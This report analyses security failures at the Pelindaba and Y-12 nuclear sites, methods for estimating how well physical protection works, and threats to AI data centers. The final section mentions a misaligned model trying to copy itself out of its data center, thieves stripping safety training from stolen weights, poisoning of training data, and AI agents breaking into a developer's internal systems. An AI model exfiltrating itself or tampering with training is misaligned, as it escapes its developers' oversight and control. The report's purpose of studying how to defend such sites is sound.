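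If these times are roughly right, detection was the more serious failure. If someone had reported the gunmen as they entered the site, even guards who took 24 minutes to respond could have reached the control center about 20 minutes before them. The gunmen were already at the door when the phone call was made, so even a three-minute response would have been too late to keep them out.

### Burglary, uranium or espionage?

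Adam said his first impression was that the two raids "must have been co-ordinated", but that he had no evidence yet (AFP, *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility*, 2007). He later called the attack "random criminality" and argued that sophisticated terrorists wouldn't have left Gerber alive. Pelindaba's general manager said he didn't think the two groups were related. Abdul Minty, a senior South African diplomat, thought the attack was probably an attempted burglary. He suggested that the men might have seen a guarded site near a busy road and assumed it held something valuable.

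Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, considers this nonsense. He told the Center for Public Integrity that nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt fence to steal a cellphone. He thinks investigators should assume the men wanted the uranium unless they can show otherwise. He also thinks the raiders' confidence suggests an insider had promised to keep the alarms quiet and the guards away. William Tobey, a senior US nuclear security official at the time, is unsure what the raiders wanted but is convinced they had inside help.

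A private investigator hired by Adam carried out the most detailed investigation and finished a 98-page report in March 2009. Necsa has never released the report, so outsiders can't check his reasoning, but people familiar with it described it for the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*. They said the investigator had concluded that the raid was carefully planned, relied on inside help and probably targeted the uranium. He also identified two suspects, whom the police reportedly never questioned.

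A third theory is that China organized the break-ins to help its own reactor project. A South African intelligence briefing from 2009, leaked to Al Jazeera, records this suspicion. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* (2015) treats the briefing as debunking the terrorism theory, but the part it quotes gives no evidence for the suspicion.

The evidence that the intruders had inside knowledge is much stronger than the evidence for any particular motive. Even Necsa has said that the men had prior knowledge of the security measures, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*. That knowledge could have come from a former employee or a contractor, so it doesn't prove that anyone on duty helped. An active insider could explain the unwatched cameras and the slow response, but so could carelessness. South Africa's nuclear regulator said its evidence pointed to negligence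 by some security staff, according to Sowetan's *No threat to reactor* (2008).

The gunmen went to the control center and are not known to have gone near the uranium vault. Taking over the control center might have been the first step in stealing the uranium, since it would have hindered the response. But the control center was also an office building with computers in it, so the gunmen may have come to steal those instead.

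Officials published little about the Pelindaba break-in. An IAEA team visited in January 2008, and the IAEA (2008) reported no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat at any time. It also said that a security upgrade plan already under way was an "appropriate basis" for protecting the site. The statement was 74 words long, and IAEA rules required the South African government to clear it. The regulator was less satisfied and ordered more security measures. It also recommended extra patrols, rotation of control room staff and clearing of vegetation that blocked the view.

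Necsa fired the two camera operators, but nobody has faced charges over the attack. Gerber, who sued Pelindaba, said investigators took ten months to interview him. The United States later paid $8 million toward better security, and Necsa spent another $1.4 million on a new fence and a stronger control center. When a reporter from the Center for Public Integrity visited some years later, the fingerprint scanners from the American-funded upgrade were not working. A guard waved the reporter through a vehicle entrance, and the same thing happened a few days later.

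### Three activists at Y-12

Much more is public about Y-12, mainly because of the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) and several congressional hearings. At around 4:20 a.m. on July 28, 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, reached the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility after cutting through three fences around it (the appeals court counted four layers of fences in all). They hung banners, spray-painted the walls and hammered on them.

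Unlike the alarms at Pelindaba, the ones at Y-12 did reach the guards. An official quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 15* said that the alarm system had received all of them. The guards didn't act on them in time:

| Stage at Y-12 | Detection | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences around the building | Alarms activated. A camera showed the activists, but its operator didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. | The time needed to cut each fence | Nobody sent an officer promptly |
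| Outer wall of the building | Officers heard hammering and assumed it was maintenance work | The activists did not try to get inside | One officer drove up and noticed the activists only when they approached the car to surrender |

The Inspector General doesn't say how many minutes the response took. The first officer to arrive did not draw a weapon or secure the area, and let the activists walk around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control.

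### Why the guards didn't react

At Y-12, a fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. The Department of Energy required sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower class, so repairs could wait. Pantex, a similar plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical.

A second device was only partly working. The Inspector General withheld the details but found that the feature that wasn't working would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Staff had tested whether the device was sending a signal, but not whether all of its features worked. Nobody knew how long the feature had been out of service.

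Frequent false alarms also made the guards less likely to react. Y-12 had recently switched to an alarm system called Argus, which was more sensitive but still used the old sensors and wiring. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Animals caused many of them, and Oak Ridge Today reported from congressional hearings that these alarms might have "numbed" the guards.

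When a camera was broken, Y-12 sent an officer to look instead, which it called a compensatory measure. Federal officials told the Inspector General that they couldn't make the contractor repair anything while a compensatory measure was in place, and one said that such measures could become permanent. Officers often discovered that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it to check an alarm.

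The officers also said that maintenance workers often turned up near the building at night without warning, so hammering before dawn didn't seem strange to them. Site officials replied that such work needed approval, in a process that included the officers' employer. The Inspector General couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

At Y-12, one contractor ran the security equipment and another supplied the guards. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013) that the two contractors communicated poorly and could each blame the other. Both contractors and the government received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect.

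Cost cutting also contributed. After the National Nuclear Security Administration told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard contractor ended nightly patrols in the site's interior and cut the number of roving patrols. The agency had also dropped plans for an additional barrier around the building before it was completed in 2008. Some officials blamed the budget, while another thought the building was strong enough without the barrier.

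### Repairs and penalties

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began repairs, but one repaired camera failed again within days. By March 2013 every camera was working, and the average repair took 6.5 hours. The government fired the guard contractor, put guards and equipment under a single contractor, and chose a new company to run the site. It also removed or reassigned six federal officials.

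The guard company fired the first officer to arrive. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the only guard who had apprehended the activists.

During the inspection that followed the breach, an inspector found the next day's written test for guards in the patrol vehicle of a guard company official. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reports that the inspectors had to rewrite the test. Scores from a test that guards had seen in advance would be a poor basis for estimating how they perform.

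False alarms proved harder to fix than cameras. From May 2012 to July 2014, more than 35 percent of the alarms that operators handled in an average month were false or nuisance alarms. Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its new security system, and an internal review estimated that fully meeting the site's needs would cost about $300 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration said the real cost was unknown.

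A jury convicted the activists of sabotage and damaging government property. The trial court sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months in prison and Rice to 35 months, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Walli* (2015). The appeals court reversed the sabotage convictions in May 2015 because the activists had not intended to harm the national defense. It upheld the convictions for property damage and sent the case back for new sentences. The activists did about $8,000 in damage, but the government also shut the plant for 15 days.

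### Which inputs were wrong?

In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the Department of Energy's security office found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detection (PD). In September the same office called the breach "a fundamental failure of the security system", according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014). Both findings could be correct, because the May review covered only the alarm system, and the alarms did activate. But PD also depends on assessing the alarms, so it was far lower in practice than the May review suggested.

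An invented example shows how much assessment matters. Suppose a site has three fences, each with a PD of 0.9. If the fences are independent, only one intruder in a thousand gets past all three undetected. Now suppose the sensors never miss anyone, but the operators have seen so many false alarms that they take only one in five seriously. PD at each fence is then 0.2, and if the operators judge each alarm separately, the chance of detection over all three is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. If a single operator decides once whether to believe the whole series of alarms, the chance is only 0.2. A fourth sensor would not help, because its alarm would go to the same operator.

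Pelindaba's defenses weren't independent either. One control box gave the intruders access to the fence's power supply, its alarms and its link to the security office. The cameras were a separate system and recorded the men, but nobody was watching the screens, so their PD was also zero. A calculation that multiplied the chances of missing the intruders at each layer would have greatly overestimated the site's probability of interruption (PI).

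The response times were also too optimistic. At Pelindaba, the three-minute estimate was probably the time needed to reach the control center, with no allowance for guards who didn't set out at once. At Y-12, each broken camera added the time an officer needed to go and look. If this adds two minutes to the 200-second response on the notional path used earlier, the simple formula still gives a PI of 0.99, because an alarm at the inner door leaves the guards 40 seconds to spare on average. In EASI, which allows for variation in the times, the delay lowers the PI from 0.98 to 0.85. Using an officer to compensate for a broken camera can therefore let through about one extra attack in eight, even if the officer always goes.

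The remaining input is the assumption that no insider is helping. If someone at Pelindaba only supplied information, the site's rating should not have changed, as long as the analyst had included a path on which the intruders switch off the alarms. If a camera operator deliberately ignored the screens, the site needed the insider analysis described earlier. The Inspector General doesn't report any insider help at Y-12, but an honest officer who silences an alarm without looking outside lowers PD as much as an insider who does it on purpose.

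Most of these errors could have been found beforehand. Y-12's managers already had the daily list of faulty equipment, so an analyst could have set PD to zero for each broken device and recalculated PI. The false alarms would have required a different check, such as sending a test intruder to the fence on an ordinary night to see whether anyone came.

### How much can two break-ins prove?

Neither break-in tested the last layers of protection around the uranium. According to Sowetan's *Attack nearly end of story* (2007), Adam said that Pelindaba's nuclear facilities had additional layers of security, which he would not describe. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's nuclear program, said there was "no way" for intruders to get into the vault. At Y-12, the activists never tried to enter the building. Thieves would have had to break in and get out with the uranium, which would probably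 have made more noise than the activists' hammering and might have brought a much stronger response. The break-ins therefore don't show that either site's system effectiveness against theft was close to zero.

A former US intelligence official was less reassured, telling the Center for Public Integrity that the Pelindaba raiders could have taken the uranium if they had been more determined. The official did not explain how they would have opened the vault, so this is hard to assess. A better reason for concern is that the time a wall delays intruders counts only after guards detect them. If guards mistake the first blows for maintenance work, the wall has to hold for longer. Nobody has published how long either vault would hold or how quickly guards would reach it, so outsiders can't calculate PI for a theft.

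It is fair to judge Y-12's guards by their reaction to harmless protesters, because the guards who dismissed the alarms hadn't seen the activists and couldn't have known they were harmless. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led a review after the breach, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that managers had assumed a site that could fight off terrorists could handle any lesser threat, so they had stopped looking at threats such as protests. That assumption can be wrong because a small, quiet group may be harder to notice than a large, violent one. A design basis threat that describes only the strongest adversary can encourage the same mistake.

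Two cases can't show how often protection fails. Successful break-ins make the news, but attempts that guards stop at the fence may not, and nobody knows how many people decided not to try. But even one case can be strong evidence against a very high estimate of the chance of detection. If Y-12 had a 999 in 1,000 chance of detecting intruders at its fences, the activists had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through undetected. The broken equipment and ignored alarms are a far more likely explanation than luck.

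There is some evidence that the problems went beyond Y-12. Finan's team found a wider pattern of poor security management in the National Nuclear Security Administration. David Trimble of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that his office had reported the same management problems in 2003. The office had also found weaknesses in alarms and sensors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2009. But Pantex was already repairing its cameras quickly, so not every site had let its equipment decay as Y-12 had.

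Pelindaba supports fewer conclusions than Y-12. The published accounts agree that the cameras recorded the men and that nobody acted, which shows that PD in service was far below what the site needed. It is still unknown whether an insider arranged this and what the men were after. If they wanted a computer, they reached it and the guards were too late. If they wanted the uranium, a man who wasn't supposed to be there made them give up with most of the path still ahead.

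## How far can the calculated numbers be trusted?

Even at a well-run site where all the equipment works, the probability of interruption (PI) depends on estimated inputs and on simplifying assumptions about sensors, guards and attackers. Some errors make a site look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, but analysts can't assume they cancel out.

### Tests and expert judgment

Analysts can test a sensor many times without damaging it, so the evidence for the probability of detection (PD) is often better than the evidence for delay times. But a small number of tests still leaves a wide range of possible values. In a made-up example from Byrum and colleagues, a microwave sensor misses two of 20 test intruders. Their best estimate of its PD is 0.86, with a statistical range of 0.67 to 0.98.

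If this sensor were on the building door of the notional path, where the fence sensor has a PD of 0.5 and guards take a slow 400 seconds to respond, the simple formula would give a PI from just under 0.84 to 0.99. Even if the guards always won, 20 tests would not show whether the site met a required system effectiveness (PE) of 0.85.

Delay tests often destroy the barrier, so far fewer are done. *Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development*, by Osborn, Brooks and Thompson, says that analysts tend to estimate delay by treating the fastest test time as the average and assuming that the true time lies within 50 percent of it. To be cautious, they may then use the shortest time in that range. But the fastest test was probably already much quicker than a typical attack, because test teams know their tools well and engineers sometimes show them the barrier's weakest parts.

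This caution can greatly change the result. Halving every delay on the notional path lowers PI from 0.98 to 0.65, the same effect as doubling the guards' response time from 200 to 400 seconds. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues warn in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (2013) that many sites can't afford the barriers that such pessimistic times seem to require.

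Both Sandia teams propose combining the few tests with expert judgment. Osborn and colleagues apply this to the chance that an adversary completes a task at all, which the usual calculation takes as certain. The experts' opinion counts as a small number of imaginary trials, with a successes and b failures. If real attackers then succeed in k of n tests, the new estimate is:

Chance of success = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

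Suppose the experts think the chance is 75 percent, and the analyst gives their opinion the weight of two trials, so a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. If one of four tests succeeds, the estimate falls to 2.5 / 6, or 42 percent. With more tests, the experts' opinion would matter less.

Small disagreements can still have large effects. Osborn and colleagues consider an attack with 60 tasks, where one expert gives each task a 99 percent chance of success and another gives it 95 percent. Both would call each task "likely" to succeed, but the whole attack succeeds 55 percent of the time by the first estimate and 5 percent by the second. An analyst could also make a site look safer just by dividing the same attack into more tasks.

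### Do sensors fail independently?

The PI formulas assume that each sensor misses intruders independently of the others. This assumption usually overrates a site, because sensors that fail together let more intruders through than the formulas predict. *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) instead lists independence among the simplifications that make the method conservative, meaning that it tends to underrate a site.

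Weather is one shared cause of missed detections. *A Stochastic Programming Approach to the Design Optimization* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2017) notes that weather, visibility and the intruder's abilities strongly affect many protection technologies. Suppose that two outdoor sensors each have a PD of 0.9 on clear nights and 0.4 in fog, and that one night in five is foggy. The average PD is 0.8, so the formula gives a 96 percent chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder. The true average is 92 percent, and the chance falls to 64 percent if the attacker waits for fog.

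Analysts can at least put a limit on the error. If the three sensors on the notional path tended to fail together as much as their PDs allow, the chance of detection would equal the best sensor's PD, so the simple formula's PI would be 0.90 instead of 0.99. This limit holds only if each PD is right for the conditions of the attack. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) lists interactions and dependencies among countermeasures as one of three key shortcomings in security at the US nuclear weapons sites it examined.

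### Does the bell curve matter?

EASI uses normal distributions, which are symmetrical, but real task times probably have a long tail of slow attempts because tools break and people get tired. Using lognormal distributions, which have such a tail, makes little difference on the notional path. With the same means and standard deviations, PI stays at 0.98 for a 200-second response and rises from 0.65 to about 0.68 for a 400-second response.

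The normal distribution fits less well when a time has two typical values. For example, guards might usually leave at once but sometimes wait several minutes for someone to confirm the alarm. A single mean and standard deviation describe neither case well.

### What 100,000 simulated attacks add

In *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2026) simulated 100,000 attacks with randomly drawn detection, communication and response values to show how uncertain EASI's single PI can be. Letting the critical detection point move with these values produced a wider range of PI than keeping it fixed. Insiders and variation in the response force stood out in their sensitivity analysis.

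The 2023 conference version of the study gives figures for five adversary strategies at a hypothetical institute. A random adversary has no plan, a rushing one ignores the sensors, and a covert one ignores the delays. Deep penetration combines rushing and stealth, and the last adversary knows the most vulnerable path. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation:

| Strategy | PI without an insider | PI if an insider removes detection and delay |
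|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Rushing | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.08 |
| Covert | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Deep penetration | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| Most vulnerable path | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

The choice of strategy changes the mean by at most 0.03 without an insider, which is less than the spread within any one strategy. An insider lowers the mean by 0.07 to 0.10. If the spread is roughly normal, about one in six simulations of the most vulnerable path with an insider has a PI below 0.67. After comparing their simulation program with EASI, Setiawan and colleagues at Texas A&M University likewise advise analysts to examine the low end of the distribution as well as the mean.

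An earlier thesis from the same university, *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, found that PI changes in proportion to PD but not to delay. Errors in the times used can therefore be harmless or very serious, depending on how much time the guards have to spare. On the notional path, PI falls from 0.98 to 0.89 when the response time increases from 200 to 300 seconds, then to 0.65 at 400 seconds.

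Ozkutuk and Chirayath also tried three distributions for the random PDs, and the mean PI hardly changed. This gives only limited reassurance, because PI changes in proportion to a change in any one PD. If the PDs vary independently, the mean PI on a given path therefore depends only on their averages, not on the shape of their distributions. The test also doesn't show whether EASI's normal distribution suits the task times.

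The most dangerous strategy differs between the thesis and the 2023 study. In the thesis, rushing gave the lowest PI at the hypothetical institute because the institute's protection was unbalanced. In the 2023 study, which used the same institute's design and a modified version of it, rushing and random attacks gave the highest PI. Changes in the design or the model can therefore reverse a ranking of adversary strategies, even when each ranking comes from many thousands of simulations.

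More simulations don't correct a wrong input either. Byrum and colleagues distinguish randomness, such as the weather on the night of an attack, from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing a sensor's true detection limit. The spread in PI includes only the uncertainty the analyst entered.

### Can a fixed path represent an adversary who adapts?

*Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design*, a Sandia training text, estimates that a typical facility has hundreds of paths to a target, and attackers can use force, deceit or stealth on each. Path analysts argue that they don't need to predict which path an attacker will choose if they protect the worst one. This is a good argument for the paths in the model, but attackers may change their behavior during the attack. If the saboteur on the notional path worked a quarter faster after hearing an alarm, PI would fall from 0.98 to 0.93.

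Detailed scenarios can include such reactions, but *Assessment of Methods for Evaluating Adequacy of Physical Protection Systems* (Chapman, 1980) points out that one scenario is likely to reveal little about the whole system and that nobody knows how many would be enough. It describes combining path analysis with detailed scenarios, much as NUSAM later did.

The National Research Council committee was more skeptical and advised against designing security for the weapons sites with probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers use to estimate the likelihood and consequences of accidents. The committee saw no comprehensive analytical basis for determining which strategies an adversary might use or how likely they were to succeed. Path analysis avoids part of this objection by assuming that an attack happens, but analysts must still estimate the chance that it succeeds. The committee did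 support structured analysis to find vulnerabilities, along with more creative ways of inventing scenarios.

### Simulations instead of multiplication

A combat simulation accounts for the link between PI and the probability of neutralization (PN), but it needs many more inputs, including how people behave under fire. Byrum and colleagues expect PN to be the main source of differences in PE because PI is already fairly high at most existing sites. In their made-up example, the accuracy and lethality of the guards' fire explain about half of the variation in PE, and adding the PD around the protected area raises this to 73 percent.

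A few hundred runs are enough to estimate the simulation's own average quite well. If defenders win 90 percent of 600 runs, the statistical margin of error is about two and a half percentage points. But this margin doesn't cover mistakes in the guards' programmed behavior or in the detection data.

### What regulators' reviews recommend

In their review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Byrum and colleagues recommend path tools for finding weak routes and combat simulations for estimating PE. Software that records and replays tabletop exercises can show that responders would get in each other's way, but it can't produce a PE.

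Simulations can include explosions and attacks beyond the design basis threat, which would be dangerous or impractical in a live exercise. But Byrum and colleagues say that software can't replace physical tests and exercises with real people, which are often the only way to discover problems such as poor training or fatigue. They also object to adjusting a simulation's inputs until its results match an exercise, as some organizations do. A match obtained this way is not evidence that the simulation is right.

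In Britain, the National Nuclear Laboratory asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to consider simulation software as an objective, quantitative way to assess physical protection. ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024) reports that an expert panel supported the software as an optional addition to existing methods. The panel thought it could help most where the risks are greatest, while the cost might be hard to justify at low-risk sites. Its value would depend on validation, good data and competent users.

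The panel's support is weaker evidence than a test would be. Its members came from the regulator and the nuclear industry, and they discussed the general idea without evaluating any particular product.

### Looking for unsafe control actions first

Some researchers think better data and simulations would not solve the main problem. *New Thoughts on Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Williams, 2018) argues that current methods may rely on untenable assumptions chosen to keep the mathematics manageable. *Socio-Technical Interactions*, also by Williams, adds that traditional design methods tend to give the same estimate of effectiveness before and after a major change in a site's culture, priorities or staff. Analysts could lower PD after such a change, but only if someone tests for the change's effects.

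Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the decisions and commands that keep a site secure, before anyone assigns probabilities. Analysts ask how each command could become unsafe. At the notional site, the alarm operator's order to send guards to the inner door could go wrong in four ways:

- The operator never gives the order.
- The operator gives it when it does harm, for example by drawing guards away from the real target.
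- The order comes too late or in the wrong sequence.
- The operator calls the guards back too soon.

The analysts then look for reasons the operator might fail to give the order, such as a cyber attack on the display, an insider's lie, or too many false alarms. STPA is useful for blended attacks because it covers all these causes in one analysis, even if different departments are responsible for them. It can also find unsafe actions that could occur while every device is working.

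STPA doesn't measure how much each problem matters. It would list both a 60-second delay in alerting the guards and the suppression of every alarm, but EASI shows that the first lowers PI on the notional path to 0.94 and the second lowers it to zero. A regulator also can't use an STPA list to check whether a site's PE is at least 0.85.

Other researchers therefore add probabilities afterward. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Dynamic Risk Assessment of Blended Threats* (Rahayu, Purba and Stepanov, 2025) uses STPA to find dangerous scenarios at a model research reactor, then simulates how they develop over time. In one scenario, false sensor data could lead operators to take the wrong action and leave them less time to take the right one. Adding probabilities makes it possible to rank problems again, but it also again requires reliable inputs.

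### Ranking upgrades and claiming a success rate

Rough numbers are often good enough to choose between upgrades at one site. Suppose that the notional site has a 400-second response and can afford either a better fence sensor, which raises PD there from 0.5 to 0.8, or a barrier that adds two minutes of delay at the target. EASI gives these values of PI under different assumptions:

| Assumption | No upgrade | Better fence sensor | Barrier at target |
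|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Every PD one-fifth lower | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Guards need 300 s | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Guards need 500 s | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The barrier is the better choice in every row, so the operator can choose it without knowing exactly how good the sensors are or how fast the guards will be. But the operator cannot promise a PI of 0.86, because PI with the barrier ranges from 0.66 to 0.96.

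A claim of absolute performance should include its uncertainty. Byrum and colleagues give a made-up example of a site with a 50 percent chance that its true PE is at least 0.89 and a 95 percent chance that it is at least 0.75. If the regulator required a PE of 0.85, the site would pass on the middle estimate but fail at 95 percent confidence.

Rankings can also go wrong if the model leaves out something important. Path analysis usually counts sabotage as successful once the attackers finish, although plant operators may still be able to prevent damage to the reactor core. Yadav and colleagues simulated four attacks on a hypothetical plant, with and without portable backup pumps and generators:

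| Attack | Chance of core damage without backup | Chance of core damage with backup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Attack A looks like the most urgent problem until the model includes the backup equipment, after which attack D does.

Comparisons need the most care when a site wants to replace one kind of protection with another. Yadav and colleagues found in simulations that their hypothetical plant could remove four guard posts and still keep the attackers' chance of success below its original level. When a site compares two barriers, an error in the guards' estimated response time affects both options. But if it removes guards because it expects operators to connect backup pumps in time, an optimistic estimate of the operators' speed makes only the option with fewer guards look better. The site would need good evidence about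 both the guards and the operators before removing the posts.

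## What would an attacker want from an AI data center?

An attacker might want to do four things to an AI data center: copy the model weights, steal the knowledge behind the model, tamper with the model or its hardware, or put the site out of action. The weights are the most valuable thing there. They are stored as a file, so someone on another continent may be able to copy them, whereas a thief at a nuclear site has to carry uranium out through a fence.

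### Why a copy is as good as the original

An attacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, avoids most of the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words.

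A stolen copy of a model's weights works exactly like the original, and an inventory would show nothing missing because the original stays in place. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that the thief can also remove the model's safety training. The developer can't monitor the copy or switch it off. This makes theft of the weights worse than unauthorized use of a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can cut off once it discovers it. In April 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, partly through insider access.

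The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. But copying them would still be trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

### Where the weights are

A model in use exists in several places at once:

- Storage servers hold the weights as files, which the developer can encrypt.
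- Accelerators, the specialized chips that run the model, need the weights in their memory. Encrypting the stored files doesn't protect this copy. RAND recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it, but considered the technology not yet ready for production in 2024.
- Backups hold further copies, perhaps at other sites.
- Developers' own machines may hold copies too. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to cut this back.
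- Cloud partners own or run many of the buildings, and some customers run a model on their own premises.

RAND warns that a less secure extra copy of a model's weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defense. Path analysis rates a site by its worst path for the same reason, but the paths to the weights may lead to several buildings in different countries.

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Most involve software flaws, stolen credentials, suppliers or recruited employees. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, from planting devices to an armed break-in or military takeover.

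An attacker may not have to break in. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, using the larger one's answers. This requires only access to the public service, though the imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models.

Thiergart also wants companies to treat AI models as a new kind of insider, because a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the data center.

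### Stealing what the developers know

Developers keep finding better ways to train and run models. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites research showing that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Knowledge of these methods can improve every model a thief builds afterward, while stolen weights provide only one model, though it is ready to use. To benefit from the methods, the thief also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers.

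This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at a RAND workshop said a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Guards at the data center can do little to prevent such leaks.

Employees can also take documents. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies.

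Two events in the fall of 2026 mainly concern this kind of theft. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the FBI's case against one of the company's engineers. The room had no camera when someone planted the device. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer nearby about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded him checking behind the television.

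Police arrested him on October 9. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he pleaded not guilty in November. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

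If the accusation is true, he was an insider whose job gave him access to the building but not the room. A thumb-sized audio recorder could not copy terabytes of weights, but it could capture an explanation of a new training method.

The second event was an intrusion at Anthropic, which runs a program that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) reports that the startup Cathedral said in October its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on *Washington Post* reporting, adds that the agents got in through other companies' business software and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models.

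Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents had not reached model weights, its AI systems' code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the whole effort apparently took longer than 12 hours. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral sees a serious gap between AI attackers' abilities and companies' defenses. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and didn't fully follow the program's rules. Cathedral replies that it minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

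The intrusion is good evidence that outsiders could reach some internal discussions, which may contain valuable knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could reach the weights. Nobody showed a route from the business systems to the weights, but the researchers were limiting their access and might not have looked for one.

### Tampering with the model or its hardware

An attacker might prefer that the developer keep using a model that no longer works properly. The attacker could cause this by corrupting the training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a trade press article, cites research finding that the number of corrupted samples needed stays nearly constant however large the dataset is, so developers can't rely on a large dataset to dilute them. Much training data comes from public sources, so the attacker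 may not need to break into the developer's network.

Hardware is another target. AI Frontiers suggests that a state could hide flaws in equipment before it reaches the data center. The altered equipment would then pass the gate checks as an ordinary delivery.

Thiergart expects sabotage to become more attractive as AI takes over more of AI research. A country that has caught up with its rival has less to gain from stealing weights, but could still gain a lot by slowing the rival down. Covert tampering might suit that purpose best, since the rival may not suspect an attack if its model gets slightly worse results.

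### Putting the site out of action

Large AI data centers are hard to hide and need a great deal of power and cooling. Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts, according to estimates in Help Net Security. A cyber attack on the power or cooling controls could stop the work without access to any of the models.

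States can also attack the buildings directly. On March 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that is part of OpenAI's Stargate project, but did not carry out the threat.

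Path analysis is little help against a drone, which doesn't have to pass through doors and may be gone before guards can get outside. A nuclear operator would rely mainly on the state to defend against a military attack like this. A cloud company can disperse its computers or harden a roof, but it can't realistically run an air defense system.

Destroying a data center doesn't destroy the model if the developer has a copy elsewhere. The developer loses computing capacity and perhaps some unfinished training. Backups make sabotage less damaging, but each one also gives thieves another target.

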